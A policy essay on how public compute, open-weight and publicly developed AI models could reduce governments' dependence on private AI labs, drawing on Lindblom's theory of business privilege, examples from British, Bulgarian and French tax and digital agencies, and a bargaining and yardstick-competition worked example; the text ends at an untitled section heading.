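# Public compute and public AI models as ways to make governments less dependent on private AI labs

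## What a government needs in order to have AI of its own

Public AI means AI models, data or computing capacity that are publicly funded, accountable to the public and open for anyone to use. Most governments have very little of it. They buy AI from a few private firms, several of which rent computing capacity from a few others. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public AI, compares it to railways, electricity and broadcasting. The group asks for free or at-cost access, ultimate public control, and funding steady enough that no private owner can later restrict access to the result. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, a primer from a Harvard research group, use a wider definition that includes utility-style regulation of private AI firms. Such regulation may change how suppliers behave, but it doesn't give a ministry an alternative to them.

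Sovereign AI means AI located or controlled within a country, whoever owns it, though politicians often use the term interchangeably with public AI. The chipmaker Nvidia uses it for computing projects that governments outside the United States support, and the research group Epoch AI finds that companies, rather than states, appear to own most of these projects. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the chip and cloud firms that sell them with the foreign oil companies of the twentieth-century Middle East. It argues that these firms turn sovereignty into a technical product, and that buying it extends the firms' reach.

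### The layers of an AI system

The AI "stack" is all the hardware and software that a working AI system needs. The bottom layer is specialised chips, which do the arithmetic. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, so almost every government outside China gets its AI chips from an American supplier, directly or through a contractor.

Chips need buildings, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it. The data centres that serve OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, enough to supply some 1.5 million American homes. Some countries run their own supercomputers, as the United States does at its national laboratories, but governments mostly use cloud companies' data centres for everyday AI.

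Compute is the capacity to train and run AI models, and it requires chips, buildings and power. Because chips differ, analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 chip as the unit. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An organization can have compute without owning chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Governments rent from the same providers, the largest of which are called hyperscalers.

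Models learn from training data, very large collections of text, images and other material. The developer normally gathers this data, so a government that buys a finished model also accepts the developer's choices about what to include. Training data is the part of AI development where governments start with something of value, since they hold laws, rulings, school examinations and archives, often in languages that commercial developers have neglected.

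Training uses data and compute to produce a model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of a neural network connect. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Private labs supply most of the models that governments use, and the leading labs sell access to their models but keep the weights.

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, is usually done for governments by the lab that made the model or by a cloud company that resells it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's Claude through their customers' existing cloud accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, those channels brought in 48% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The same three companies also rent compute to Anthropic and build or sell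 models that compete with Claude, so a ministry that switches from one AI supplier to another may still be paying the same cloud company.

The top layer is applications, the programs a civil servant opens, such as a chat window or a tool that summarises complaints. Microsoft and other software companies supply most of these, often with consultants who adapt them to the office.

Controlling one layer of AI infrastructure does not guarantee control of the whole. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that losing control of any layer limits control of the layers above it, even if those layers are sound. Because supply chains are global, it considers partial sovereignty the realistic outcome for most AI infrastructure installations. *Sovereign AI* (2025) applies the point to laws that require firms to store data within the country. Such laws may help regulators, but they leave the country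 dependent on foreign cloud services and models.

### Why training and running are separate bills

A government that trains its own AI model pays a large cost for training before anyone can use it, then a small cost for inference each time the model answers a request. A government that downloads somebody else's model avoids the training cost, or pays only to adapt the model, but it still pays for inference on every request.

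A public programme that budgets for only one big training run leaves out most of the compute that a leading lab pays for before that run. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of that, and at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use, according to the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs.

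Inference has also become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Longer computation raises running costs. A machine suited to training may also be a poor fit for serving a million civil servants at the same time.

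### What open weights allow

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access through an interface it controls. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep taxpayers' records there, adapt the model to national law, and go on using it whatever the developer later decides. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

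A government can easily download an open model, but running a large one takes many chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in early November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 after heavy compression, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill seventy of them, or eighteen after compression. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on one.

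Open weights also come without the training data and code, which only a fully open model includes, so an outsider cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it. Nor is a successor guaranteed, so a government that relies on open weights depends on their developers staying willing and able to publish new ones. The strongest open weights now come from Chinese labs, and the United States has been tightening the rules on those labs renting advanced chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that one of these labs, Zhipu AI, has delayed its releases.

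### What "the frontier" means in late 2026

The frontier is the level of the most capable current models, and a frontier lab is a company that trains them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each open-weight model trails the frontier, counting from the date a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

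A combined score can hide differences between tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* it put two leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Both measurements leave out models the labs have not released. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Some models are available only to customers the developer approves, and governments have also had to ask for access. In April 2026 the British tax authority was seeking access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own systems before any wider release of the model, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Wants to Test Its Systems With Anthropic Mythos* (2026). A public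 programme that stays within six months of the best publicly available models may serve well for office work, but a government would learn little from it about what the labs are holding back.

### Three things a government can build or fund

Public compute is processing capacity that a public body owns or allocates by public rules. Europe's main example is EuroHPC, a network of publicly owned supercomputers. In June 2026 the European Commission awarded the winner of a competition up to 2.5% of the network's capacity for one year. *Sovereign Compute*, published on the commentary site aicentral, reports that in return the winner had to commit to open science, broad public access and coverage of all 24 official EU languages. Public compute replaces the cloud company, but not the chip designer.

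Publicly developed models are built by public institutions, or by consortia that use public money or machines under public conditions. EUROPA, the consortium that won the European competition, is to produce an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). Domyn, a private Italian company, leads the consortium. A model can thus be called "publicly developed" because of the machines and conditions under which it is built, even if its engineers work for a private company.

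A public frontier lab needs a permanent staff and a research programme as well as machines. Seven European countries announced one, the European Future AI Initiative, on 2 December 2026. Under the plan described in Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states will own the non-profit lab, which will hire researchers, choose projects and allocate computing time. The states are considering a contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year for five years. The founding partners include the American chip designer AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, and the private side has promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The lab plans to study models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science rather than build a rival to ChatGPT. It should open in 2027, according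 to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

### A tax office that wants an assistant

Britain's tax office, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), bought an AI assistant for its staff. It is rolling out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 28,000 staff and aims to reach 50,000, according to Wall (2026) in *How HMRC is building a world-class AI-driven tax system for the UK*, an article on Microsoft's own site. Horton (2026) puts the number of licences at 29,000 in *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*. Microsoft supplies the application and arranges for the model to be run. HMRC decides who may use it and for what, and officials with tax expertise sign off any decision, but HMRC controls very little below the application. Plenty of useful government AI is far from the frontier. HMRC has also used older kinds of machine learning for years, and its AI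 chief credits them with a benefit of £8 billion over the last couple of years.

Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, by contrast, has an assistant that uses only open-weight models on hardware under institutional control. It searches tax and social security law and drafts answers, and the agency plans for more than 7,000 employees to use it daily. The main model, BgGPT, comes from INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University. INSAIT considers it competitive with paid products for the agency's tasks, though this is the developer's own assessment. Bulgaria looks independent at the top of the stack, since the application, the inference and the Bulgarian training text are all under Bulgarian control.

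BgGPT builds on Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google. *BgGPT 1.0* (2024) describes an early version, which INSAIT made by continuing to train Gemma 2 on over 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) of Bulgarian and English, using a merging technique that preserved the original model's English. Google also gave cloud credits for the training, and its total support for INSAIT exceeds $6 million, by INSAIT's own count. If Google withdrew its support, the tax office could keep using its copy of the weights, but INSAIT would need another base model and other machines to train the next version. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* is right that weakness in one layer limits control over the layers above it, but in the Bulgarian case the limit would take perhaps a year or two to have an effect, which leaves time to find another supplier.

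France's digital directorate agreed with the French company Mistral to test Mistral's proprietary models in state software until June 2026, on dedicated infrastructure from the French cloud provider Outscale (DINUM, 2025). The arrangement replaces American firms as model supplier and cloud host, which makes it sovereign AI. It is not public AI, because the state still depends on a private firm that keeps its model weights.

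It is less clear whether public compute, models and laboratories could weaken the large AI firms' political advantage. Those firms have business privilege, the influence that comes from officials' dependence on them for economic results, even when nobody lobbies. Schneier and colleagues expect public alternatives to make governments more independent of companies whose interests may conflict with the public's, but the alternatives may be too small to matter. Five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while EUROPA will have at most a fortieth of one public network for one year. The Bulgarian solution can help a tax office that needs its questions answered, but it would do nothing for a finance minister who is counting on the next data centre to be built.

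## Business privilege and four kinds of dependence on AI firms

A finance minister who is counting on a new data centre will be careful with the company that plans to build it. Charles Lindblom, a political economist at Yale, developed a general theory of this caution in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He and his Yale colleague Robert Dahl had earlier helped to found pluralism, the view that public policy results from constant bargaining among many competing interest groups. Lindblom now argued that business is not just another interest group, because governments need firms to do something that no other group can do. He called this the privileged position of business.

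### Lindblom's argument

*Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland's long essay on the book, sets out the argument, which begins with what voters expect of their government. Business largely controls jobs, prices, growth and living standards, and a depression or high unemployment can bring a government down. Ministers therefore ask how every policy will affect firms, even in foreign affairs.

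But voters care about more than growth, and sometimes they want officials to turn investment away. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a newsletter essay, describes a city council in New Brunswick that voted unanimously to stop a data centre, and 188 groups in two dozen American states that were coordinating legal strategies. It puts the AI projects blocked or delayed at $162 billion, without separating the two. Lindblom argued that business gets a great deal, not that it always wins, and that stagnation follows when it doesn't get enough. The premise fits finance ministries much better than city councils, because a national government answers for total employment, while a city can refuse one data centre without visibly affecting it.

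The next premise is that private firms decide where investment and jobs go. Customers can refuse what a firm offers, but they don't choose its technology, its location, how it organises work or what it pays its managers. The market also doesn't determine exactly how much a firm should invest when future demand is uncertain. AI fits this description well. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

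Cedric Sandford, who reviewed the book in 1979, objected that British trade unions seemed to have as much control over output and employment as business did. Lindblom had anticipated this objection. He conceded in the book that British unions were unusually strong and that some people blamed them for Britain's economic stagnation, but he argued that if those people were right, it only proved how much business influence a market economy needs. Blokland thinks later events vindicated Lindblom, since British union membership fell from 13 million in 1979 to 6.4 million in 2021. The fall does suggest that the unions' power was fragile. But the argument about stagnation is a poor defence, because it counts both the victories and the defeats of business as evidence for the theory. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared Lindblom's picture to Catch-22, because in it democracy suffers when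 business gets its way and the economy suffers when it doesn't.

Lindblom's third premise is that a government in a market economy has to attract firms with subsidies, tax breaks, infrastructure and helpful laws because it can't order them to perform. Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg, an investment of about €5 billion in a state with an annual output of about €74 billion. To accommodate the factory, Brandenburg faced having to change zoning plans, clear 300 hectares of forest, move a railway station two kilometres and find water in the driest region of Germany. Ministers met Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and posted admiring photographs of the site. The law still applied to Tesla, which had planned to start production in July 2021 but opened the factory in March 2022 because reviews and appeals held up the permits.

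Governments do give firms orders, sometimes drastic ones. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists the tools they can use against AI companies, including fines, antitrust suits, compulsory safety tests, and control over access to chips and electricity. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* presents as punishment for the company's resistance. Lindblom also noted that some firms take orders willingly. Defence contractors accept close government control in return for assured profits, and he suggested offering other industries the same deal.

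In *Business and Bureaucracy*, a critique written at the RAND Corporation, McNaugher (1980) agreed that the Pentagon could control its contractors but gave a different reason, which was that many of them had no other customer. Firms with alternatives were harder to win over. When the Atomic Energy Commission offered assured profits for building experimental nuclear power plants, only a few companies accepted, without much enthusiasm, because companies could make plenty of money elsewhere.

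AI labs also have many other customers. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million, according to *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, a column in The Star by the Bloomberg writer Gautam Mukunda. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every four days in the first half of 2026. Government orders can stop an AI company from doing something, and cutting off its electricity certainly would, but neither power can make a company build a data centre it doesn't want to build.

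If the three premises hold, officials will defer to business even without lobbying. Lindblom wrote that an official who understands the job "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" into granting business its privileged position. The official drops a policy after seeing that it might reduce investment.

However, business often loses. *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (Vogel 1987) challenged political scientists' growing belief that Lindblom and Dahl were right about corporations. An article in American Affairs cites Mark Smith's study of the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, as evidence that organised business groups have limited influence. Political spending by AI billionaires hasn't always succeeded either. Mukunda reports that they spent more than $29 million on a Democratic primary in New York, backing different candidates. The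 winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed.

One can reply that these were defeats for lobbying and campaign money, which Lindblom treated as a separate source of power. Business privilege would act earlier, by keeping officials from drafting some bills at all. This is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, since nobody keeps a list of the laws that ministers decided not to propose.

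Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, offers a version of the business privilege argument that is easier to test. Business and the state depend on each other, and the balance varies. Only some companies have leverage over governments, and some states can play companies off against each other. Privilege therefore has to be assessed case by case. For an AI company, the useful question is what a particular government would lose if the company refused its requests.

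### What AI firms hold besides investment

Lindblom was writing about manufacturers and oil companies, whose power over government came mostly from their investment. Orange Pill Wiki's entry *Philippe Lemoine* credits the philosopher with a February 2026 essay that applies Lindblom's theory to AI labs. In the entry's account, governments already needed firms to invest, and now they also need firms to explain the technology. The entry appears to be machine-written and is poor evidence of what Lemoine argued, or even that the essay exists.

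Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, reaches the same idea through the political economist Susan Strange rather than Lindblom. Strange used "structural power" to mean the ability to shape the conditions in which everyone else must operate. Herrera argues that in AI this power comes from controlling finance, chips, cloud platforms and standards as well as models.

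*Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025), a policy analysis from a Vienna institute, compares today's technology companies with the oil majors. Oil companies had leverage over prices and jobs, and they were governments' main source of technical information about oil, but the United States government never depended on them for its own administration. Technology companies now store its records, carry its communications and increasingly supply the software it uses to analyse information.

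In June 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat with the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, at their summit in France. Mukunda writes that the leaders treated them like peers. The invitation shows how important governments think these companies are, but not why. A prime minister might want the labs' data centres, their products, their knowledge of what is coming, or assurance that the US government won't cut off access. A public alternative would affect each of these needs differently.

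### Supply dependence

Supply dependence is a government's need for a firm's AI to do its own work. HMRC depends on Microsoft in this way to some extent, since tens of thousands of its staff have the company's AI assistant. The American military is a more dramatic example. It reportedly used Anthropic's systems in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and it has been in a dispute with the company over Anthropic's refusal to let its models power fully autonomous weapons.

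Späth and Molinero Junior describe a loop in which agencies hand complex work to a technology company and come to depend on it, which gives the company political leverage that helps it win more work. The loop is weakest at the step from dependence to leverage, because an agency that can change suppliers within a month depends on AI but hardly on any one company. Leverage grows as switching gets harder, so it is greatest where an office has built its records, software and staff training around a single product.

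Public AI can reduce supply dependence more than the other three kinds. No company can switch off the Bulgarian tax agency's assistant, for example, and the model behind it only needs to be good enough for the work. Public compute helps even without a public model, because it lets a government run open-weight models without renting from a hyperscaler. Supply dependence is harder to reduce for work that needs a frontier model, such as finding weaknesses in government systems before attackers do.

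### Knowledge dependence

Officials also need firms to tell them what AI can do and what risks it carries. HMRC was in this position in April 2026, when it sought access to Claude Mythos. Developers keep back information even about models already on sale. Singh and Reuel point to GPT-4, an earlier model whose size, hardware, training data and training method OpenAI declined to disclose. They argue this kind of secrecy makes it harder for any oversight body to hold a developer to account.

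Späth and Molinero Junior cite court filings, reported in 2025, which indicate that Meta shut down its own research into Facebook's effects on mental health after finding causal evidence of harm. AI regulators could similarly be unaware of harms that labs have found, since the labs run most of the relevant experiments.

Officials who know little about AI are easier to persuade. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how AI companies capture regulation and found that the two most common methods were shaping public debate and knowledge, and evading or contesting the law. The most common arguments in defence of this influence were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest forbids it. Any of these arguments could be true of a particular rule, but an official with no independent knowledge has trouble telling when.

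A public laboratory or model project can partly fix this. Engineers who have trained a large model know roughly what a safety test costs and how long it takes, so they can check a company's complaint that a proposed rule is unworkable. With public compute, they can also test open-weight models without asking anyone's permission. They still cannot see what a private lab keeps unreleased, and a law that compels disclosure would help more with that than a public model. Staffing is another problem, because top AI companies have offered some researchers multi-year contracts worth around a hundred million dollars, as Späth and Molinero Junior note, and no civil service pays that much.

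### Foreign-control dependence

Foreign-control dependence means that another government can order its firms to cut off service. Singh and Reuel's example is the US export controls on advanced AI chips to China, which the US government tightened again in 2026 to cover more of the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. The chip companies would have kept selling, so being good customers did not protect Chinese buyers.

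This kind of dependence is easy to confuse with supply dependence because HMRC has both. Microsoft could end the service, and the American government could order Microsoft to end it. An American agency that buys the same product has to worry only about its supplier, and a French ministry that uses Mistral's models on French servers is in much the same position.

Späth and Molinero Junior think Europe faces more than the risk of a cut-off. They argue that Europeans will find Washington's behaviour harder to predict as American technology companies become more involved in running the American government. They want core government functions to run on publicly accountable infrastructure, with the same priority as energy or defence.

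However, a private national company can keep a service out of a foreign government's reach as well as a ministry can, so public ownership isn't what gives the protection here. A public supercomputer full of American chips will keep running through an embargo, but its owner may be unable to replace the chips when they wear out. Downloaded weights are safer because no government can recall them. The access disputes of 2026 made these risks less hypothetical.

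### Investment dependence

Investment dependence is a government's need for private AI spending to keep growth, jobs and tax revenue up. This is the kind of dependence Lindblom wrote about, and it may already be large in the United States. Savage Minds' *Big Tech and Democracy*, a commentary from November 2026, says that AI accounted for one-third of American economic growth in 2026. That figure is not an official statistic, but even if the true share were half as large, a president would worry about losing that growth before an election.

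Small countries can be exposed too. The technology industry, of which AI is only a part, produced 17.7% of Singapore's output in 2024. Singh and Reuel suggest that AI companies could deter strict oversight there just by threatening to relocate. In the United States, companies can also appeal to the national interest. AI Now Institute's *Big Tech enters the war business* describes how they present themselves as defenders of a civilisation, treat calls for accountability as harmful to the nation, and so come to seem "too strategically important to fail".

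The main difficulty with public AI as a remedy for business privilege is that a public model provides almost none of the construction, electricity contracts, salaries and taxes that the minister is counting on. If a company cancels a data centre because of a new law, the jobs are lost even if the ministry has an excellent public model. A successful public model might even make the minister's problem slightly worse by taking customers from the companies whose investment the government wants.

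Public compute comes closer to reducing dependence on private investment, because a government that builds a data centre is itself investing. But the effect is proportional to the spending, and public spending is small. Anthropic spent around ten times as much on compute and infrastructure in six months as the private partners in EFAI, Europe's planned public laboratory, have promised over five years. Much of what a public computing centre spends also goes to the same chip designers.

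Nationalisation would go further. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) observe that the founders of both labs feared unrestrained corporate AI, and that market incentives then turned the labs into the kind of company they had feared. Public ownership would take investment decisions away from private managers. The state would also have to pay for the investment, just after investors had refused to.

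McNaugher's critique of Lindblom raises a further problem with this route. The Pentagon's purchasing offices could overrule contractors, but defence secretaries struggled to change how those offices worked. McNaugher concluded that a large apparatus for controlling business would have its own bureaucratic veto. A nationalised lab whose thousands of staff had their own ideas about its mission could be just as hard for a minister to direct.

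Investment dependence is much weaker in countries that have little AI investment to lose. Lindblom's theory therefore applies most strongly to the United States and the few other places where AI companies build on a large scale. A government that expects no big data centres may still depend heavily on foreign labs for their services, but services are easier to replace than investment.

### When the threat to withdraw is empty

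Even where investment matters, public AI could make some laws easier to pass. Suppose a government wants to require outside testing before a company releases a new model. The company can threaten to withdraw its products from government offices or to build its next data centre in another country. If the offices can switch to a public model on public machines, the first threat loses its force. The government still has to worry about losing the data centre, but it has one fewer reason to shelve the law.

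How much this helps depends on which warning was holding the minister back. In a country with few data centres, it may have been the warning about losing service, and a modest public programme could then make a real difference. In the United States, it is more likely to be the warning about losing investment, and a public model would help much less.

There is a good case that such warnings are already mostly empty. A company that leaves a market loses its revenue there, and it can't move the data centres it has already built, so only future ones are at stake. Other companies would also be happy to take over its contracts. Competition among private suppliers might therefore protect a government as well as a public model would, and more cheaply.

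For ordinary purchases that is probably right. A safety law is different because it applies to the whole industry. If every leading lab objects to the same rule, a government can't escape the pressure by switching labs, and several of the labs also rely on the same few cloud companies. A public supplier helps here because it has no reason to join a boycott.

Officials would already have to believe in the public alternative, though. In Lindblom's account, they give way to the reactions they expect from companies, often before any company has said anything, so a public model still two years from completion won't change which laws they are willing to propose. An assistant that a tax office already uses every day might change this, at least for the work it covers.

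## How a public alternative changes a bargain: outside options and yardsticks

A tax office with a working public assistant can negotiate harder with Microsoft, even if it keeps buying from Microsoft. If the public assistant is good enough to use, the office has an outside option to fall back on if the talks fail. If the office knows what the assistant costs to run, it also has a yardstick for judging whether Microsoft's price is fair. Some public projects provide only one of these. Published accounts may make a mediocre model a decent yardstick even though it is a poor fallback. A heavily subsidised model may be good enough to fall back on but a poor guide to a fair price.

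### What counts as a public option

Americans know the phrase "public option" mostly from arguments about health insurance. Law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott gave it a wider meaning in their 2019 book *The Public Option*. *Reviving Public Action*, their reply to one of the book's critics, defines it as universal, affordable public provision that coexists with private provision. Sitaraman's examples in Vanderbilt University's *Public options can strengthen society* (2019) include public schools and swimming pools.

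The book distinguishes two kinds of public option. A baseline option gives everyone a basic benefit and lets people buy more, as Social Security and Medicare do in the United States. A competitive option competes with private firms for customers, as the post office does with FedEx.

The critical review in Democracy Journal complained that the book also counts early government spending on roads, canals and railways, which stretches the term "public option" too far to be useful. The complaint is fair and applies to AI too. A supercomputer available only to a few winning projects is hardly a public option. Neither is the Bulgarian tax agency's assistant, since only the agency's staff can use it, although it still strengthens the agency's bargaining position with other suppliers.

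For AI, the best-known proposal comes from the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) calls for public institutions to develop and run models under democratic control, as a baseline that private AI must match or beat to win business. In Sitaraman and Alstott's terms, this is a competitive public option, despite the word "baseline". Schneier's earlier *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* applies the baseline to ethical development practices as well as price and quality.

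Their 2026 article responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund to take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They object that a government with such a stake would profit from weak regulation and rising share prices. In their view, Norway's shares in oil companies have made its government more reluctant to act on climate change. A shareholding may also bring in money and board seats, but unlike a public alternative, it doesn't give a ministry anything to use if the company refuses to serve it.

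### A worked example

Suppose a year of an AI service is worth 100 to a state and costs a firm 20 to provide, in any unit of money. Any price between 20 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and their combined gain is 80. Bargaining theorists often assume that the two sides split the gain equally, in which case each gets 40 and the price is 60.

Now suppose the state has a public model that would be worth 50 to it after running costs. If the talks fail, the state still has that 50, so a deal for the private service adds only 30 (its value of 100, minus the firm's cost of 20 and the state's fallback of 50). The two sides split the 30 equally, so the firm covers its cost of 20 and earns 15. The state pays 35 instead of 60, without having to use the public model.

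A weak public model helps much less. If it is worth only 10 to the state, the gain from a deal is 70, the firm earns 35, and the price is 55. In general, the price is (service's value + firm's cost − alternative's worth) / 2, so each extra unit the alternative is worth lowers the price by half a unit.

| Worth of the public model to the state | Price | Firm's profit | State's net gain | Saving on the price |
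|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 55 | 35 | 45 | 5 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 65 | 25 |

The state also has to pay for the engineers, machines and new versions that keep the alternative usable. If that costs 10 a year, the better model still leaves the state 15 ahead, but the weak one leaves it 5 behind. The state saves on every contract, while much of the upkeep costs the same however many contracts there are. A government that negotiates for forty agencies, or a group of governments that share one model, can therefore justify an alternative that a single agency couldn't.

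The equal split, and so the price of 35, assumes that the tax office uses the public assistant throughout the dispute and collects its benefit every day. A public model is less useful if the state can switch to it only by abandoning the talks for good. The state expects to gain 40 from the private service, so it wouldn't leave for an alternative worth 10, and a firm that knows this can hold the price at 60. Leaving for an alternative worth 50 is a believable threat, but the firm only has to match that alternative by charging 50.

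By this second line of reasoning, the good model saves 10 instead of 25, and the weak one saves nothing. So a public model that some offices already use is a much better bargaining tool than one that nobody uses yet.

The "price" can be something other than money, such as a clause about who keeps the data or a change the company wants in a safety bill. The arithmetic is the same as long as the company is threatening to withhold something the public model can replace. A public model can't replace a data centre, so the price stays at 60 if the company threatens to withhold one.

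### Why not just use another private lab?

The main objection is that governments already have outside options. Suppose a second lab offers a service worth 90 to the state for 40. If talks with the first lab fail, the state is left with 50, the same as with the public model. The price is therefore 35 again, and the state has spent nothing to create its outside option.

The values of a state's alternatives also can't be added together, because a state that breaks off talks will use the best one it has. A public model worth 50 doesn't help if a rival lab already offers one worth 50. Ministries can choose among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several smaller firms, and they can download open-weight models for free. In ordinary purchasing, a public model would have to be better than all of these to lower the price at all.

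The objection fails when all the private alternatives disappear together, either because every lab opposes the same rule or because one foreign government can cut them all off. The state's fallback then drops from 50 to zero, however many labs it had to choose from, and a public model worth 50 would restore it. If this had a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, the public model would be worth an average of 5 a year as insurance, on top of any saving in price. That would justify some upkeep, though perhaps not much.

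Even with more competition among private labs, a government that buys from them doesn't learn in detail how they train their models. In *Build AI by the People, for the People*, Schneier rejects a "public buyer" model, in which the US government would license private models, for this reason. He accepts that public development might mean lower quality and slower progress, but thinks wider access would be worth it. A finance ministry might disagree, but it could still value knowing what a model costs to make.

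### Yardstick competition

In the worked example, both sides knew that the service cost the firm 20, but usually only the firm knows its cost. If it could persuade the state that its cost was 50, an equal split would put the price at 75 instead of 60, and the firm would keep the extra 15.

Regulators of monopolies have the same problem, and a second one as well. A monopoly that is allowed to charge what it spends has little reason to spend less. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed avoiding this by basing the price a firm receives on the costs of other, identical firms. In the simplest version, the price is the average of those firms' costs, excluding its own.

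Suppose three local power companies each spend 100 to produce a unit of electricity. Under ordinary cost-based regulation, a company that cuts its cost to 80 soon has to charge 80 and gains nothing. Shleifer's rule instead sets each company's price at the average cost of the others, so this company still charges 100 and keeps the 20. The other two must now charge 90, the average of 80 and 100, and they lose 10 on every unit until they catch up. Once all three spend 80, all three charge 80, and customers get the whole saving. Shleifer showed that under this rule each firm cuts costs as far as is worthwhile for society.

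The American health programme Medicare pays hospitals in much the same way, as Shleifer noted. It sorts patients into groups by diagnosis and pays a set amount for each group, so a hospital that treats a patient for less keeps the difference. The rule can also account for differences between firms that the regulator can observe. For example, the regulator could adjust payments to a hospital in an expensive city for local wages.

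Yardstick regulation also partly solves the problem of hidden costs, because a firm can't raise its own price by exaggerating its costs. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* describes a remaining difficulty, the "ratchet effect", in which a firm hides its efficiency because it expects the regulator to demand more of it later. Information about similar firms makes this easier to detect. Yang and Zentefis (2023), in *Regulating Oligopolistic Competition*, find that under their assumptions a regulator doesn't need to see costs. It can ask a few competing firms for prices, then tax or subsidise the firms and cap each one's price according to what its rivals posted.

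All these schemes use the firms to check one another, so they work badly if the firms cooperate. A public producer can help because its managers gain nothing from making AI, or electricity, look expensive to the government. Having a public producer also gives the regulator at least one set of accounts to inspect, even when there is only one private firm.

The public producer in Sitaraman and Alstott's book is a looser yardstick than Shleifer's identical firms. In their Jotwell review of the book, Rosalind Dixon and Richard Holden explain that public provision is supposed to discipline private firms by showing consumers what a service really costs. No regulator has to set a price. This looser yardstick is the one that could apply to AI, since governments don't set the price of AI models.

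Dixon and Holden point out that an unsubsidised public option may do little for people who are expensive to serve, and that a generous subsidy can drive private firms out and leave taxpayers with the bill. Their example is the US Postal Service, which lost $3.9 billion in a year on revenue of $70.6 billion. Customers can learn little about the cost of delivery from a stamp price that depends on such losses. But the same subsidy makes the postal service a better fallback for anyone unhappy with FedEx, so a government that wants a strong outside option may have to accept a worse yardstick.

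### The Navy's armour plant

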